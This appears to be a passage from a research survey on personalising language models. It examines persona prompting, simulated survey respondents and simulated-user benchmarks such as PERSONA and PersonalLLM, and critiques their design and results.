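The wording of a profile matters too. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) tested five open models with nine ways of describing 15 combinations of race and gender. A prompt could address the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), describe a third person, or present the attributes as interview questions and answers. It could also name the group or imply it with a title and surname, such as Ms. Garcia.

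When the models described themselves in these roles, the interview format and the surnames produced fewer stereotyped words, such as "resilience" for Black personas. Some models switched from English to another language when a prompt called them Hispanic, but did so much less often with these two formats. An interview can contain the same attributes as a direct instruction, so missing information can't explain a difference in their results.

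The benefit for predicting opinions was smaller. Lutz and colleagues measured the distance between the models' answers to 100 OpinionQA questions and those of the real groups. Random answers would score 0.25. For the best model, OLMo-2-7B, the distance fell from about 0.14 to 0.12 with an interview that named the group. Two of the largest models did worse than random. One of them, Llama-3.3-70B, was good at picking the group's majority opinion but usually put more than 99.9% of its probability on a single option. Here again, a measure of how well a model reproduces a group's spread of opinion penalises it for making one confident guess.

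### Information the model does not use

A profile can also contain useful information that a model fails to use. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) separates a person's general tendency to give high or low numbers from their views on particular questions, which are what matter for predicting choices. On a dataset with detailed records of about 2,000 people, the language model recovered about a third of the variation in the general tendency and a tenth of that in views on particular questions. The paper does not establish whether the personas lacked the relevant information or the model failed to use it.

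In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) turned the World Values Survey into statements such as "I don't believe in life after death" and asked models to pick the ones a given respondent would endorse. They tested the models on 800 respondents, withholding each person's answers to the test questions.

| Method | Right |
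|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no information | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o, 200 of the person's own statements | 63.5% |
| The most common choice worldwide | 65.0% |
| Small Llama model trained on other people's demographics and choices | 67.4% |
| Small Llama model trained on other people's statements and choices | 73.5% |

Adding a demographic profile improved GPT-4o's guesses by 5.5 points, but always picking the world's most common answer did better than GPT-4o with either a profile or 200 of the person's own statements. The improvement is therefore not clear evidence of personalisation. The profile may mostly have moved the model's guesses closer to how survey respondents answer in general.

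The two trained models learned from other respondents how attributes relate to values. In these models, using a person's demographics improved on the common answer by about 2.4 points, and using the person's own statements did so by about 8.5 points. The demographic information given to GPT-4o was therefore weak, and GPT-4o made poor use of the much better information in people's statements.

Profiles have not become much more informative with models newer than GPT-4o. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, used a long-running panel of Dutch households to predict people's answers from 2023 onwards. On the panel's regular questions, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers with no information about the respondent and 50.7% with 34 background variables. Adding a summary of the person's earlier answers, together with the most relevant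 of those answers, raised this to 53.1%. The gain of about three points from background variables is close to the four that Hwang and colleagues found with text-davinci-003.

### Which questions, which people, which attributes

Jia and colleagues found that personas were most accurate on questions where people mostly agree, and for respondents who usually give common answers. Personas were least accurate for unusual people on divisive questions. Guessing close to the group's typical answer would produce the same pattern. This is discouraging for personalisation, because personas are least accurate for the same people a pooled model serves worst.

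Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, seem to find the opposite. They tested six open models on the questions from American and German surveys where people's answers varied most and least. Personas worked better on the questions with the most variation. But the study measured how closely the simulated population's answers matched the real distribution, without checking who gave which answer. If half of a population says yes, a model that assigns "yes" to the wrong half matches the distribution perfectly but gets every individual wrong.

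The two results are therefore compatible. Without personas, a model tends to repeat one answer, which poorly represents a divided public. Personas make the answers more varied, which helps a pollster estimate the overall split even if the model assigns views to the wrong people. But an assistant serves one person at a time, so errors that cancel out across a population still affect individual users.

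A demographic profile doesn't always help, even when the goal is to describe a population. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) gave two small models, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B, eight attributes of American respondents to the World Values Survey and found no clear overall improvement. Results for most questions hardly changed, while those for a few questions and some underrepresented groups changed a great deal. Both models are weak by current standards. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, too, the only models that lost accuracy were the two smallest.

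The choice of attributes makes a large difference. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) used GPT-4.1-mini to simulate answers to ten questions from the American National Election Studies. The divergence from the real distribution, where 0 is a perfect match, was 0.265 with no profile and 0.090 with a full one. Removing party and ideology from the full profile raised it to 0.186, so these two attributes accounted for slightly more than half of the improvement. Removing ideology alone raised it only to 0.098, presumably because party gives much the same information. Both attributes should matter less on subjects further from politics.

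Fröhling and colleagues compared ways of choosing five attributes for each question. Picking those most correlated with the answer in real survey data worked better than asking a language model which ones mattered. The candidates included attitudes and behaviour as well as demographics. Only 38 of the 207 variables in the US General Social Survey were socio-demographic, so the best personas probably consisted largely of other opinions. Choosing attributes by correlation also requires real people's answers to the same question or a similar one. Pollsters may have such answers, but developers of general assistants rarely have them for the questions users ask.

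## Simulated users built from attributes: PERSONA and similar testbeds

Polls and annotation datasets contain only the answers that people have already given. PRISM has a similar limit, because its participants rated answers they saw in late 2023, and nobody has rated the different answers that a newer model will write. Rehiring the participants for every new model would be slow and expensive. A simulated user is a program that stands in for a person and states preferences between answers. It can judge any answer immediately, so developers can test each new model on the same users. Developers also choose each simulated user's preferences, so they can check whether a method correctly infers them.

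The simplest way to make a simulated user is to prompt a model with a persona and have it choose between answers. *PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) is a testbed of this kind, with 1,586 personas, 3,868 prompts and 317,200 preference pairs.

### How PERSONA makes a person

Castricato and colleagues took the basic attributes from the American Community Survey, for which the US Census Bureau publishes anonymised individual records. These records show far more than ordinary census tables about which ages, occupations and incomes occur together. GPT-4 then checked each profile and rejected about 8.5% as contradictory. A real person's record should rarely contradict itself, so either the sampling mixed attributes from different people or GPT-4 rejected some unusual but real combinations. The second would be worse for a testbed, because a pooled model serves unusual people worst.

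The researchers then gave each persona a level, from extremely low to extremely high, on each of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They took quirks, mannerisms and core values from a list they had compiled by hand, and used GPT-4 to fill in open-ended attributes such as lifestyle.

The full list has 33 attributes. One example persona is a 73-year-old retired manager born in the Philippines, a married Democrat with an income of $178,900 who gardens and who gestures while speaking. Another is a ten-year-old girl who hums while concentrating and whose political views are listed as "Too young to have political views".

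PERSONA's mix of personas closely matches the census on the attributes that Castricato and colleagues compared. But the census survey doesn't ask about party or religion, so these had to come from elsewhere, and party was often the most useful thing to know about a person in the polling studies. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) describes this as a general problem, because real-world data about people is too fragmented for researchers to reassemble realistic whole individuals from it. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) builds personas much as PERSONA does, starting from census attributes and having a language model fill in the rest, and acknowledges that each individual is fictitious even where the population statistics are right.

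### How PERSONA makes a preference pair

The prompts come from PRISM. Castricato and colleagues dropped any that had no question mark or fewer than five words, and used GPT-4 to remove those it classified as uncontroversial. This left 3,868 of the original 8,011 prompts, split into 3,000 for training and 868 for testing.

PERSONA matches prompts to personas at random. In PRISM, people chose their own topics, so a model could learn which groups tend to raise a topic and assume the user shares their opinions, without learning anything about the individual. Random matching prevents this but is less realistic, since a ten-year-old persona may have to judge answers to a contested political question.

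Each pair then takes four steps:

1. GPT-4 answers the prompt without seeing the persona. This is the generic answer.
2. GPT-4 reads the persona and criticises the generic answer from that person's point of view.
3. GPT-4 rewrites the answer in line with the criticism, without mentioning the persona's attributes.
4. The dataset records that the persona prefers the rewrite.

Each persona has 200 such pairs, half for training and half for testing, for a total of 317,200. The fourth step is an assumption, because no simulated user chooses between the answers. When GPT-4 later played the personas and made that choice, it picked the rewrite 96% of the time. But GPT-4 had also written both answers, so this mostly shows that it can identify which one it tailored.

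A bigger problem is that the rewrite is always the preferred answer. The criticism prompt states that the persona prefers short answers and will hate a long one, and the rewrite prompt requires fewer tokens (roughly, words) than the original. This presumably keeps rewrites from being preferred just for their length, but it also gives every simulated user the same preference for short answers. A pooled reward model that learned only to prefer the shorter answer would be right on every pair where GPT-4 followed the length instruction, without using any information about the persona. High held-out accuracy on these pairs is therefore not evidence of personalisation.

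An other-user control would fix this. A researcher could pair two personas' rewrites for the same prompt and check whether each persona prefers its own. The data already allow this, since each of the 3,000 training prompts has rewrites for about 79 personas.

### Which attributes matter, and how models scored

Castricato and colleagues ran a leave-one-out test to find out how much each attribute matters, and found that no single attribute dominated. For each attribute, they made 40 personas from three other attributes, then copied each persona and added the attribute being tested. A language model judged tailored answers to 20 questions, once as each version, and Cohen's kappa measured how well the two sets of choices agreed. Lower agreement meant that the added attribute had changed the choices more.

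This describes how a language model plays a role, and real people may differ. The test personas also had only three or four attributes, and one more attribute would probably change less in a full profile of 33.

The accompanying benchmark, PERSONA Bench, tests whole answers. A model answers a prompt, and GPT-4, which is given the persona, judges whether the answer still needs revision to suit that person. Models given no information about the persona passed only about 5% of the time, almost regardless of their size. This standard is very strict because GPT-4 checks for missing personalisation, so the result doesn't mean that 95% of generic answers would disappoint a real person.

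Every model tested did best when it was given the persona and asked to summarise the parts relevant to the question before answering. The summaries most often left out age and lifestyle, perhaps because these were least relevant to PRISM's questions. It is unclear whether reasoning step by step (chain of thought) also helps. According to the paper's main text, it lowered scores, often badly, but according to the caption of the results chart, it did better than answering directly.

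All these scores come from models of 2024 or earlier, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, and are now outdated. The design has lasted better, but it rests on a strong assumption. A PERSONA user has no preferences beyond those that GPT-4 infers from the profile, so a model given the same profile has, in principle, all the information it needs to predict them. Among real people, Hu and Collier found that demographics explained at most about a tenth of the variation in judgements. A method could therefore do very well on PERSONA by using profiles effectively, yet gain little from the profiles of real users.

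### Eighty people playing a part

Castricato and colleagues compared the role-playing with human choices. They recruited 80 participants through Prolific, an online research site, and assigned each of 20 personas to four of them. The participants answered ten questions by picking the answer their persona would prefer, and the researchers took the majority view of three of the four. GPT-4 showed substantial agreement with these majorities, with a kappa of mostly 0.6 to 0.8. Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large agreed with them even more.

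But the participants were imitating the personas too, since they were told to choose as the persona would and ignore their own preferences. High agreement therefore shows that GPT-4 and the participants have a similar idea of what, say, a retired liberal gardener would like, and that idea could be a stereotype. The task may also have been easy, because some of the answers had been rewritten for the persona and participants only had to spot the tailoring.

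In a real test, people who have these attributes would have to judge the answers themselves. PRISM-X later compared simulated users with the people they represented.

Studies of this kind often give weak evidence about whom their personas represent. In *Whose Personae?*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed 63 peer-reviewed studies, including PERSONA, published at leading AI conferences between 2023 and early 2025. Only 35% of the studies discussed whether their personas were representative, and 43% were about an undifferentiated "general population". The interaction was artificial in 60% of them. A common example is giving the model a list of someone's demographic traits, which real users rarely do.

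PERSONA specifies its population better than most of these studies, since it samples from census records and lists its restriction to the United States as a limitation. But Batzner and colleagues point out that realistic demographics do not guarantee that an experiment resembles real use.

### Preset tastes instead of attributes

A designer can specify simulated users' preferences directly instead of guessing what, say, a 73-year-old likes. *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) did this a year before PERSONA. Each of its simulated users wants answers that are written for either an elementary school pupil or a PhD student, either concise or thorough, and either friendly or unfriendly, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible users.

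To make the training data, a language model wrote pairs of answers to 10,000 prompts while following one of the six preferences, and GPT-4 picked the answer that followed it better. Jang and colleagues then trained six versions of Tulu-7B, a small open model, one for each preference. To serve a particular user, they merge the three relevant versions by taking a weighted average of their parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves:

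merged model = w₁ × version 1 + w₂ × version 2 + w₃ × version 3

where the weights add up to 1. Nobody has to train a model on the combination itself. With n two-way choices there are 2ⁿ possible users, but the method needs only 2n training runs. When the researchers added sassy and sarcastic tones, the number of users rose from 8 to 16, and two more runs were enough.

They compared this with three other approaches. One was ordinary pooled training, in which GPT-4 had labelled the generally better answer. Another simply stated the user's three preferences in the prompt. The third, joint training, produced a single model by reinforcement learning on all eight combinations. GPT-4 and 24 crowdworkers judged answers to 50 prompts for each of the eight users, one preference at a time, and the answer that was ahead overall won. The percentages are the first method's share of wins, without ties:

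| Comparison | GPT-4 as judge | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Merging against pooled training | 54.9% | 55.0% |
| Merging against preferences in the prompt | 55.0% | 62.5% |
| Merging against joint training | 53.0% | 43.8% |
| Preferences in the prompt against pooled training | 62.2% | 47.3% |

The two kinds of judge disagree about the winner in the last two rows. Each figure is based on at most 400 comparisons, so some of the disagreement may be chance, but a gap of 15 points over prompting is harder to explain that way. This is a bad sign for simulated users generally, because GPT-4's task here was fairly easy. It only had to judge whether an answer was, for instance, concise or friendly, without inferring an invented person's tastes.

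The merged models also gave something up. When GPT-4 judged general helpfulness instead of the user's preferences, pooled training came first.

Preset tastes make it clear what a simulated user wants, but they leave out most of what makes real preferences difficult. A real person may want a beginner's explanation of tax law and an expert's account of their own field, whereas a user in Jang and colleagues' data wants the same level of expertise on every topic. The method also requires users to state their preferences, so it doesn't test whether a model can discover them.

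### Personality questionnaires from real people

*Personality Alignment of Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yang and Zhang, 2024) uses data from real people. Its dataset, PAPI, contains personality questionnaires that 307,313 volunteers completed online between 1998 and 2019. Respondents rated how accurately each statement described them on a five-point scale.

A model learns from a person's answers to a 120-item questionnaire, then answers a 300-item one as that person would. For each of the Big Five traits, the score is the average distance between the model's answers and the person's. The composite score is their sum, and lower is better. Two features make the test easier than it sounds. The longer questionnaire contains the shorter one, so unless the researchers removed the overlap, the model has already seen the answers to 40% of the test. They also grouped the respondents into 300 clusters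 and tested the person nearest the centre of each, which leaves out the people who fit their cluster least well.

Zhu and colleagues also introduced a method called personality activation search (PAS). It looks for the parts of a network whose internal activity best separates statements a person agrees with from those they reject, and shifts that activity in the person's direction as the model answers. The model's parameters stay the same. The main results were as follows:

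| Model and method | Composite score | Average error per trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, PAS | 4.41 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o, examples in the prompt | 4.42 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3 8B, examples in the prompt | 5.96 | 1.19 |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 7.45 | 1.49 |

As a rough baseline, always choosing the middle option would be off by 1.2 points on average if a person used all five options equally often. Only the first two rows clearly improve on that.

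PAPI uses data from real people, but it measures how they describe themselves, and a good assistant need not resemble its user. An anxious person, for example, may want calm answers. To test whether resemblance helps, Zhu and colleagues had human evaluators fill in the 120-item questionnaire and then judge answers to 300 general prompts. The evaluators preferred an assistant aligned to their own personality over the original Llama 3 70B in 38% of comparisons and called 31% ties. That leaves 31% for the original, so the advantage was small.

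An assistant aligned to the reverse of the evaluator's answers did worse. This comparison resembles an other-user control, but it is weak because most people probably describe themselves as fairly kind and careful, so the reversed assistant may have been unpleasant for anyone to use. A better control would use another evaluator's answers.

### Revisions of PERSONA and larger collections

SynthLabs, where PERSONA's two lead authors worked, later released the benchmark as software called *PERSONA Bench*, with an added "comparison" test. This test uses pairs of personas and questions whose correct answer differs between the two, and checks the model's answers against the known correct ones. One generic answer can't be right for both personas, so the test avoids the main weakness of the original pairs. SynthLabs considers it the most reliable of its tests, but a question with an objectively correct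 answer for each person probably has little to do with taste.

Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, observe that neither PRISM nor PERSONA shows that models trained on it personalise effectively. Chelsea Finn is an author of both FSPO and PERSONA. They created their own synthetic preferences with two changes that address problems described above. If a persona was too vague to determine a choice, they had a language model add detail until the persona did determine one. They also had a model generate several viewpoints on a question and wrote answers from each, so that the better answer could depend on who was asking.

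The resulting model beat an unpersonalised one 87% of the time with simulated users, averaged over three kinds of task, and 70% of the time with real people, who judged only open-ended answers. The benefit carried over to real users, which PERSONA had not shown, but it was smaller, so a score on simulated users alone would have been too optimistic.

Other projects have concentrated on scale. Tencent's PersonaHub is a set of a billion personas drawn from web data. It is meant to make synthetic training data more varied, since a model writes different maths problems or instructions when it takes on different personas. The released file is far smaller, with 200,000 personas according to *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026). *Polypersona* (2025) used several thousand of these to simulate survey responses. Personas used for surveys should resemble a population, which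 is unnecessary for producing varied maths problems.

Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, measured how closely public collections resemble one. Three language models filled in a Big Five questionnaire as 5,000 personas from each collection, and the researchers compared the spread of scores with that of a million real respondents. They used four measures of distance, for which 0 is a perfect match. The averages were:

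| Source of the personas | Average distance from real respondents |
|---|---|
| No persona, random sampling only | 0.92 |
| PersonaHub | 0.45 |
| Profiles invented by GPT-4o | 0.42 |
| Summaries of real people's social media posts | 0.26 |
| The same summaries, selected to fit the human data | 0.19 |

The last figure overstates the fit, because Hu and colleagues selected the personas using the same million respondents. On three other questionnaires, the summaries of real posts scored 0.24 and the selected ones 0.23, while PersonaHub scored 0.35. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from starting with real people's writing. As with the simulated polls, though, a good match to a population doesn't show that any individual persona is accurate.

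The largest collection so far is *MatrAIx* (2026), which has 8.3 billion records, about one for every person alive, and a schema of 1,290 attributes. In 400 controlled trials, its agents correctly displayed or suppressed an assigned behaviour 91.5% of the time. Like PERSONA's human check, these trials measure how well a model follows an assigned persona, but not how closely that persona resembles a real person.

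Accuracy matters less if the aim is to find out where a product fails. *Persona Generators* (2026) produces personas that cover unusual opinions, so that developers can test a system on atypical users. Even for this purpose, it recommends using synthetic personas to complement human participants rather than replace them.

Two other projects do not use invented profiles. *MPTA* (2025) builds its personas from real survey respondents. Zollo and colleagues argue that persona prompting produces more uniform preferences than real people have, and they built PersonalLLM's users from reward models instead of personas.

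## Simulated users built from reward models: PersonalLLM

To create the simulated users in PersonalLLM, Zollo and colleagues took ten reward models that other developers had already trained and mixed their scores in different proportions for each user. This avoids relying on a language model to guess what each invented person would like, as persona-based testbeds do.

PersonalLLM aims to simulate a large population of users, because a method for new users may need to learn from thousands of earlier ones, as search engines do. It also aims to give them preferences that no simple attribute, such as race or a liking for short answers, could summarise. It tries to avoid using GPT-4 as a judge, since GPT-4 is expensive, is closed to inspection and changes over time.

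### The prompts and answers

Zollo and colleagues collected 37,919 prompts from public datasets, dropped any over 2,400 characters and drew 10,402 of the rest at random. About 78% come from two datasets that Anthropic built to train helpful assistants. Eight leading models of 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, each answered every prompt. The researchers set aside 9,402 prompts for training and 1,000 for testing.

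Ordinary preference data often pairs a good answer with a bad one, so most people agree about which is better. PersonalLLM is meant to offer eight good answers to each prompt that people could reasonably disagree about. In the paper's example, someone asks what to try in Italy, and the answers suggest pizza in Naples, shopping in Milan or the history of the Colosseum.

Some prompts leave much less room for taste. The sample record in the paper's appendix, for example, contains a request for five words that rhyme with "cat". All eight answers are short lists of mostly the same words, with a few oddities such as GPT-4o's "chat".

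### How weights make a user

The ten reward models scored all eight answers to every prompt, which gives 832,160 scores. A user is a set of ten weights, none of them negative, that add up to 1. The user's score for an answer is the weighted sum:

user's score = w₁ × score from model 1 + w₂ × score from model 2 + … + w₁₀ × score from model 10

The user prefers whichever answer has the highest total. Once the scores are stored, a new user costs only ten more numbers.

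A small example with two reward models and three answers shows what this allows and what it rules out:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward model 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| User with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | **1.8** | 1.05 | 0.1 |
| User with weights 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.4 | **1.4** | 0.8 |

The first user chooses A and the second chooses B. The choice switches at a weight of 0.6 on model 1, where A and B tie. No simulated user can choose C, because both models score it below B and weights cannot be negative. A real person might well choose C, perhaps because it mentions their home town.

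Mixing reward models can also favour an answer that none of them ranks first. Suppose model 1 had scored answers A, B and C as 3, 2 and 0, and model 2 had scored them 0, 2 and 3. A user with equal weights would choose B, which would score 2 against 1.5 for each of the others.

A reward model's influence on a simulated user depends on the spread of its scores as well as its weight, because the formula doesn't put the ten scores on a common scale. If one model's scores span 20 points and another's span one point, a user who weights the two equally will nearly always prefer the response that the first model scores higher.

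### Choosing how much users differ

Zollo and colleagues draw each user's weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which divides a whole into random shares. The parameter α controls how uneven the shares are. When α is 1, every possible division is equally likely. When it is far above 1, each reward model gets a weight close to 10%, so the users all want nearly the same thing. When it is close to 0, almost all of a user's weight falls on one model.

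The properties of the distribution show how quickly this happens. With ten reward models, the squares of a user's weights add up to (α + 1) / (10α + 1) on average, and a user's largest weight can never be smaller than that sum. This gives a minimum for the average largest weight:

| α | Average weight on a user's main reward model |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | At least 55% |
| 0.05 | At least 70% |
| 0.01 | At least 92% |
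| 0.001 | At least 99% |

Zollo and colleagues found that simulated users cluster very tightly around the ten reward models when α is 0.01, and they used 0.05 for their main experiments. Even at 0.05, a typical user's preferences come mostly from one reward model, with some influence from a few others.

The ten reward models may also represent fewer than ten distinct tastes. Three come from OpenAssistant and another three from a single developer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Models from the same developer may share training data and so make similar judgements.

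### The comparison with persona prompting

Zollo and colleagues tested whether their simulated users disagree enough to be useful by having 1,000 of them choose among the eight answers to each test prompt. One answer won a majority for only about half of the prompts, compared with close to 90% for users made by persona prompting.

For roughly 60% of prompts, at least five of the eight answers were the favourite of at least one of PersonalLLM's simulated users, compared with about 30% with persona prompting. The persona-based users also strongly favoured the answers of four of the eight models, while PersonalLLM's users spread their votes more widely.

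However, this was a weak version of persona prompting. PersonalLLM added a description from PersonaHub to the prompt of one of its ten reward models and recorded how that model scored the answers, whereas PERSONA asks GPT-4 to play each person. (The preprint reports 500 personas and the conference version reports 1,000.) Developers train reward models to score answers to ordinary prompts, so this one may have largely ignored the descriptions. Ten reward models would probably disagree more than one reward model with varied instructions, regardless of how well personas simulate users.

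The amount of disagreement is also adjustable: lowering α increases it, so a diverse population is not in itself an achievement. Zollo and colleagues say that persona prompting gives homogeneous preferences "relative to humans", but their comparison includes no human choices among these answers, so we don't know whether real people are closer to the 50% or the 90%.

### Where the disagreement comes from

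Dong and colleagues analysed a version of PersonalLLM with eight users, each apparently a single reward model. At least one user disagreed with the others on 87% of answer pairs, but only one or two users dissented on most of these (71% of all pairs). At least 30% of the users, meaning three or more of the eight, went against the majority on the other 16%.

Much of this disagreement comes from one simulated user, a reward model whose preferences matched the majority's on only 33% of pairs. It must have differed from the majority on about three-quarters of the contested pairs. Removing it could make the population's preferences look far more uniform.

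The original list of ten includes an odd choice, PKU-Alignment's *Beaver's Cost Model*, which is used to train models to be harmless. Cost models of this kind give higher scores to more harmful answers, but PersonalLLM's formula treats a higher score as better. Unless the researchers reversed the sign, a user with most of their weight on this model would prefer the most harmful of the eight answers. A score that runs in the wrong direction could produce a user like the one in Dong and colleagues' data, but so could a reward model with unusual training.

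However, the tastes are not all strange. For each of 1,000 users, Zollo and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts whether an answer was the user's favourite or least favourite of the eight. Some regressions used measures of tone and content, and others used features such as length, punctuation and the number of list items. Users generally favoured educational answers and disliked very formal ones, though to different degrees. They had no shared preference for length or bulleted lists. This is an advantage over PERSONA, where every simulated user prefers the shorter answer whenever GPT-4 followed its instructions.

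Users also disagreed more about prompts containing words such as "imagine", "opinion" or "poem" than about prompts beginning with "who", "when" or "where". A method tested on PersonalLLM therefore has to learn when to personalise as well as how, because facts such as the date of a battle should not change with the user's tastes.

Most developers train reward models to predict what people in general like. Where the ten models disagree about good answers, they may reflect the tastes of different groups of raters, or some of them may be wrong. The simulation treats every difference as a matter of taste. In the "cat" example, a simulated user will nearly always have a definite favourite among the eight lists, because the weighted sums are unlikely to tie exactly, but few real people would care which list they got.

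### The match with opinion polls

Zollo and colleagues also compared their simulated users with real people by having the simulated users answer the poll questions in OpinionQA. The score is 1 minus the distance between the simulated and real distributions of answers, averaged over questions, so 1 would be a perfect match. PersonalLLM's users scored 0.839 against the US population as a whole, higher than any language model in Santurkar and colleagues' study. They also scored highest for 59 of the 60 demographic groups.

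These scores are less impressive than they seem, because a good score evidently doesn't require much understanding of people's opinions. A model can do well simply by not putting all its probability on one option. OpenAI's small early model ada scored higher than the far more capable text-davinci-003 for every group. For Black respondents, ada scored 0.823 and text-davinci-003 scored 0.702.

The simulated population also scored 0.834 against Democrats and 0.812 against Republicans. The two parties disagree on many political questions, so a population that scores above 0.8 against both can't closely resemble either.

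As with the simulated polls, even a perfect score would not show that any simulated user resembles a person. If we shuffled the answers to each question separately among the simulated users, the score would stay at 0.839, but each user would have a random collection of opinions. To test individual users, we would need to find the simulated user who best matches a real respondent on some questions, then check whether the two agree on the rest.

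### Learning from a user's own examples

The first of the paper's two experiments tests whether a chatbot can personalise its answers from a few examples in the prompt, without any training. Zollo and colleagues created 1,000 new users and gave each of them one test prompt. The chatbot was Llama 3 8B, a much weaker model than those that wrote the eight answers.

For each user, the researchers found the five prompts most similar to the test prompt and looked up the user's favourite and least favourite answers to them. They then gave the chatbot one, three or five of these examples in one of four forms:

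- the favourite answers only
- both the favourites and the least favourites
- the least favourites only, labelled as disliked
- the least favourites only, wrongly labelled as liked

They scored the chatbot's new answer with the user's own weighted sum, and counted how often it beat GPT-4o's answer to the same prompt.

Showing Llama 3 8B only the favourite answers worked best. Adding the least favourite answers should in principle have helped, since a liked and a disliked answer together give more information than the liked answer alone, but the model evidently couldn't use the contrast.

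The chatbot did better with examples of any kind than with none, even when they were wrongly labelled. Zollo and colleagues explain that even a user's least favourite answer came from a stronger model, so the chatbot could learn to write better from it. The gain from adding examples therefore doesn't measure personalisation alone, since part of it would benefit any user.

The chatbot improved more when the prompt correctly labelled the least favourite answers as disliked than when it presented them as favourites. But an answer that one user ranks last may also seem somewhat worse to most users, so avoiding it could again help everybody. The researchers could have separated this general benefit from personalization with an other-user control, in which the chatbot is given a different user's favourite answers to the same five prompts. Those answers would be equally well written but would reflect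 someone else's taste.

### Borrowing from similar users

In the second experiment, the user's history is less helpful. Each of the 1,000 users has a history of favourite and least favourite answers to five randomly chosen prompts, which may be unrelated to their current question. This is a version of the cold start problem, which also affects long-standing users who raise a new subject.

To help with this, the chatbot can draw on a database of 10,000 earlier users, each with recorded preferences on 50 prompts. The method has three steps:

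1. Represent every user as a list of numbers calculated from the answers they liked and disliked.
2. Find the 20 earlier users whose lists are most similar to the new user's.
3. Among those users' 1,000 records, pick the three whose prompts are closest to the new question, and put the favourite answers in the chatbot's prompt.

Zollo and colleagues compared three ways of doing the first step. All of them use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. One averages the embeddings of the answers that a user liked, and another averages those of the answers they disliked. The third uses both:

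user = average of (embedding of the liked answer − embedding of the disliked answer)

Subtracting removes much of what the two answers have in common, such as their subject, and leaves the direction of the user's taste. The chatbot did better with this third version than with the user's own five examples. The improvement was small, which the researchers attribute to a fairly naive method.

Some of that improvement may come from having more examples to search, rather than from the similarity of the users. A pool of 1,000 records is much more likely than five random prompts to contain something close to the new question, and the first experiment showed that relevant examples from a strong model help anyway. Drawing the 20 earlier users at random would have shown how large this effect is. The choice of users does seem to matter somewhat, because all three versions search equally large pools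 and the one using subtraction worked best.

The simulation also makes similar users easy to find. At an α of 0.05, most users strongly favour one of ten reward models, so for any new user the database should contain about 1,000 earlier users with the same main reward model. Real people may not have so many close matches. Dong and colleagues matched a new user to the most similar of a handful of existing users and applied that person's reward model, but this did only marginally better than a pooled model.

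A company using this method would also put one customer's conversations into another customer's prompt. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that this may be impossible in fields such as medicine and call for methods that protect privacy.

### The ImageNet defence

Zollo and colleagues list realism among the benchmark's limitations and don't claim that their simulated users closely resemble people. They defend the benchmark by analogy with ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs that computer vision researchers used for years to compare their methods. They argue that telling 120 breeds of dog apart is an unrealistic task, but was hard enough that progress on ImageNet meant progress on real applications. They expect the same of PersonalLLM, and note that recommender-system researchers already test their methods on simulated rewards.

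I find the analogy to ImageNet only partly convincing. ImageNet's task was artificial, but its photographs showed real dogs, whose breeds didn't depend on the benchmark. In PersonalLLM, the simulated users' preferences are artificial, and they are what a method has to learn. A method could improve its score by learning regularities in the ten reward models that no human population shares.

A better argument for the testbed is that it can evaluate newly written answers. Researchers who work with recorded choices usually ask a language model to judge such answers, but *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) points out that these judges tend to favour majority tastes. In PersonalLLM, the ten reward models can score any new text, and combining those scores using a simulated user's weights gives that user's exact score for the text.

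PersonalLLM can also serve as a minimum standard, because its simulated users have simple, stable tastes that a researcher can look up. A method that fails to learn those tastes is unlikely to do better with people, but success is weaker evidence that a method will work for them.

### Users who never change their minds

One reason is that the users, unlike people, are perfectly consistent. A PersonalLLM user whose totals for two answers differ by 0.01 makes the same choice every time, just as if they differed by 10. (The scores themselves can shift slightly with the number of answers that a reward model processes at once, so Zollo and colleagues scored them one at a time.)

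Because the simulated users choose consistently, a new user's tastes are easy to discover. Suppose α is so low that every user follows one of the ten reward models. A method that knows the ten models only has to work out which one the user follows. Each choice between two answers can rule out about half of the candidates, so four well-chosen pairs would be enough. If the user sometimes chose inconsistently, the method would need more pairs and a way to handle contradictory evidence.

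A newer simulator, from *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), deals with this. Its users also score options with a weighted sum, but they choose randomly, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, so a small gap in score makes the choice close to a coin flip. The simulator also includes a population whose tastes have no shared structure. A method should gain little there from other users' data, so a large gain would suggest that something else is responsible. However, the simulator represents questions as lists of numbers and contains no text, so it can't test whether an assistant writes better answers.

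PersonalLLM's users are also stable over time, since their weights never change. Zollo and colleagues suggest extending the testbed so that preferences drift, which would require methods to balance old evidence against new.

### Linear methods on a linear simulation

Another objection is that PersonalLLM gives an advantage to methods that share its assumptions. It makes each user's reward a weighted sum of a few shared scores, and several popular methods model people the same way. LoRe, for example, learns the shared scores from many users' choices and then estimates each person's weights, which are non-negative and add up to 1. With ten shared scores, it could in principle reproduce every PersonalLLM user exactly.

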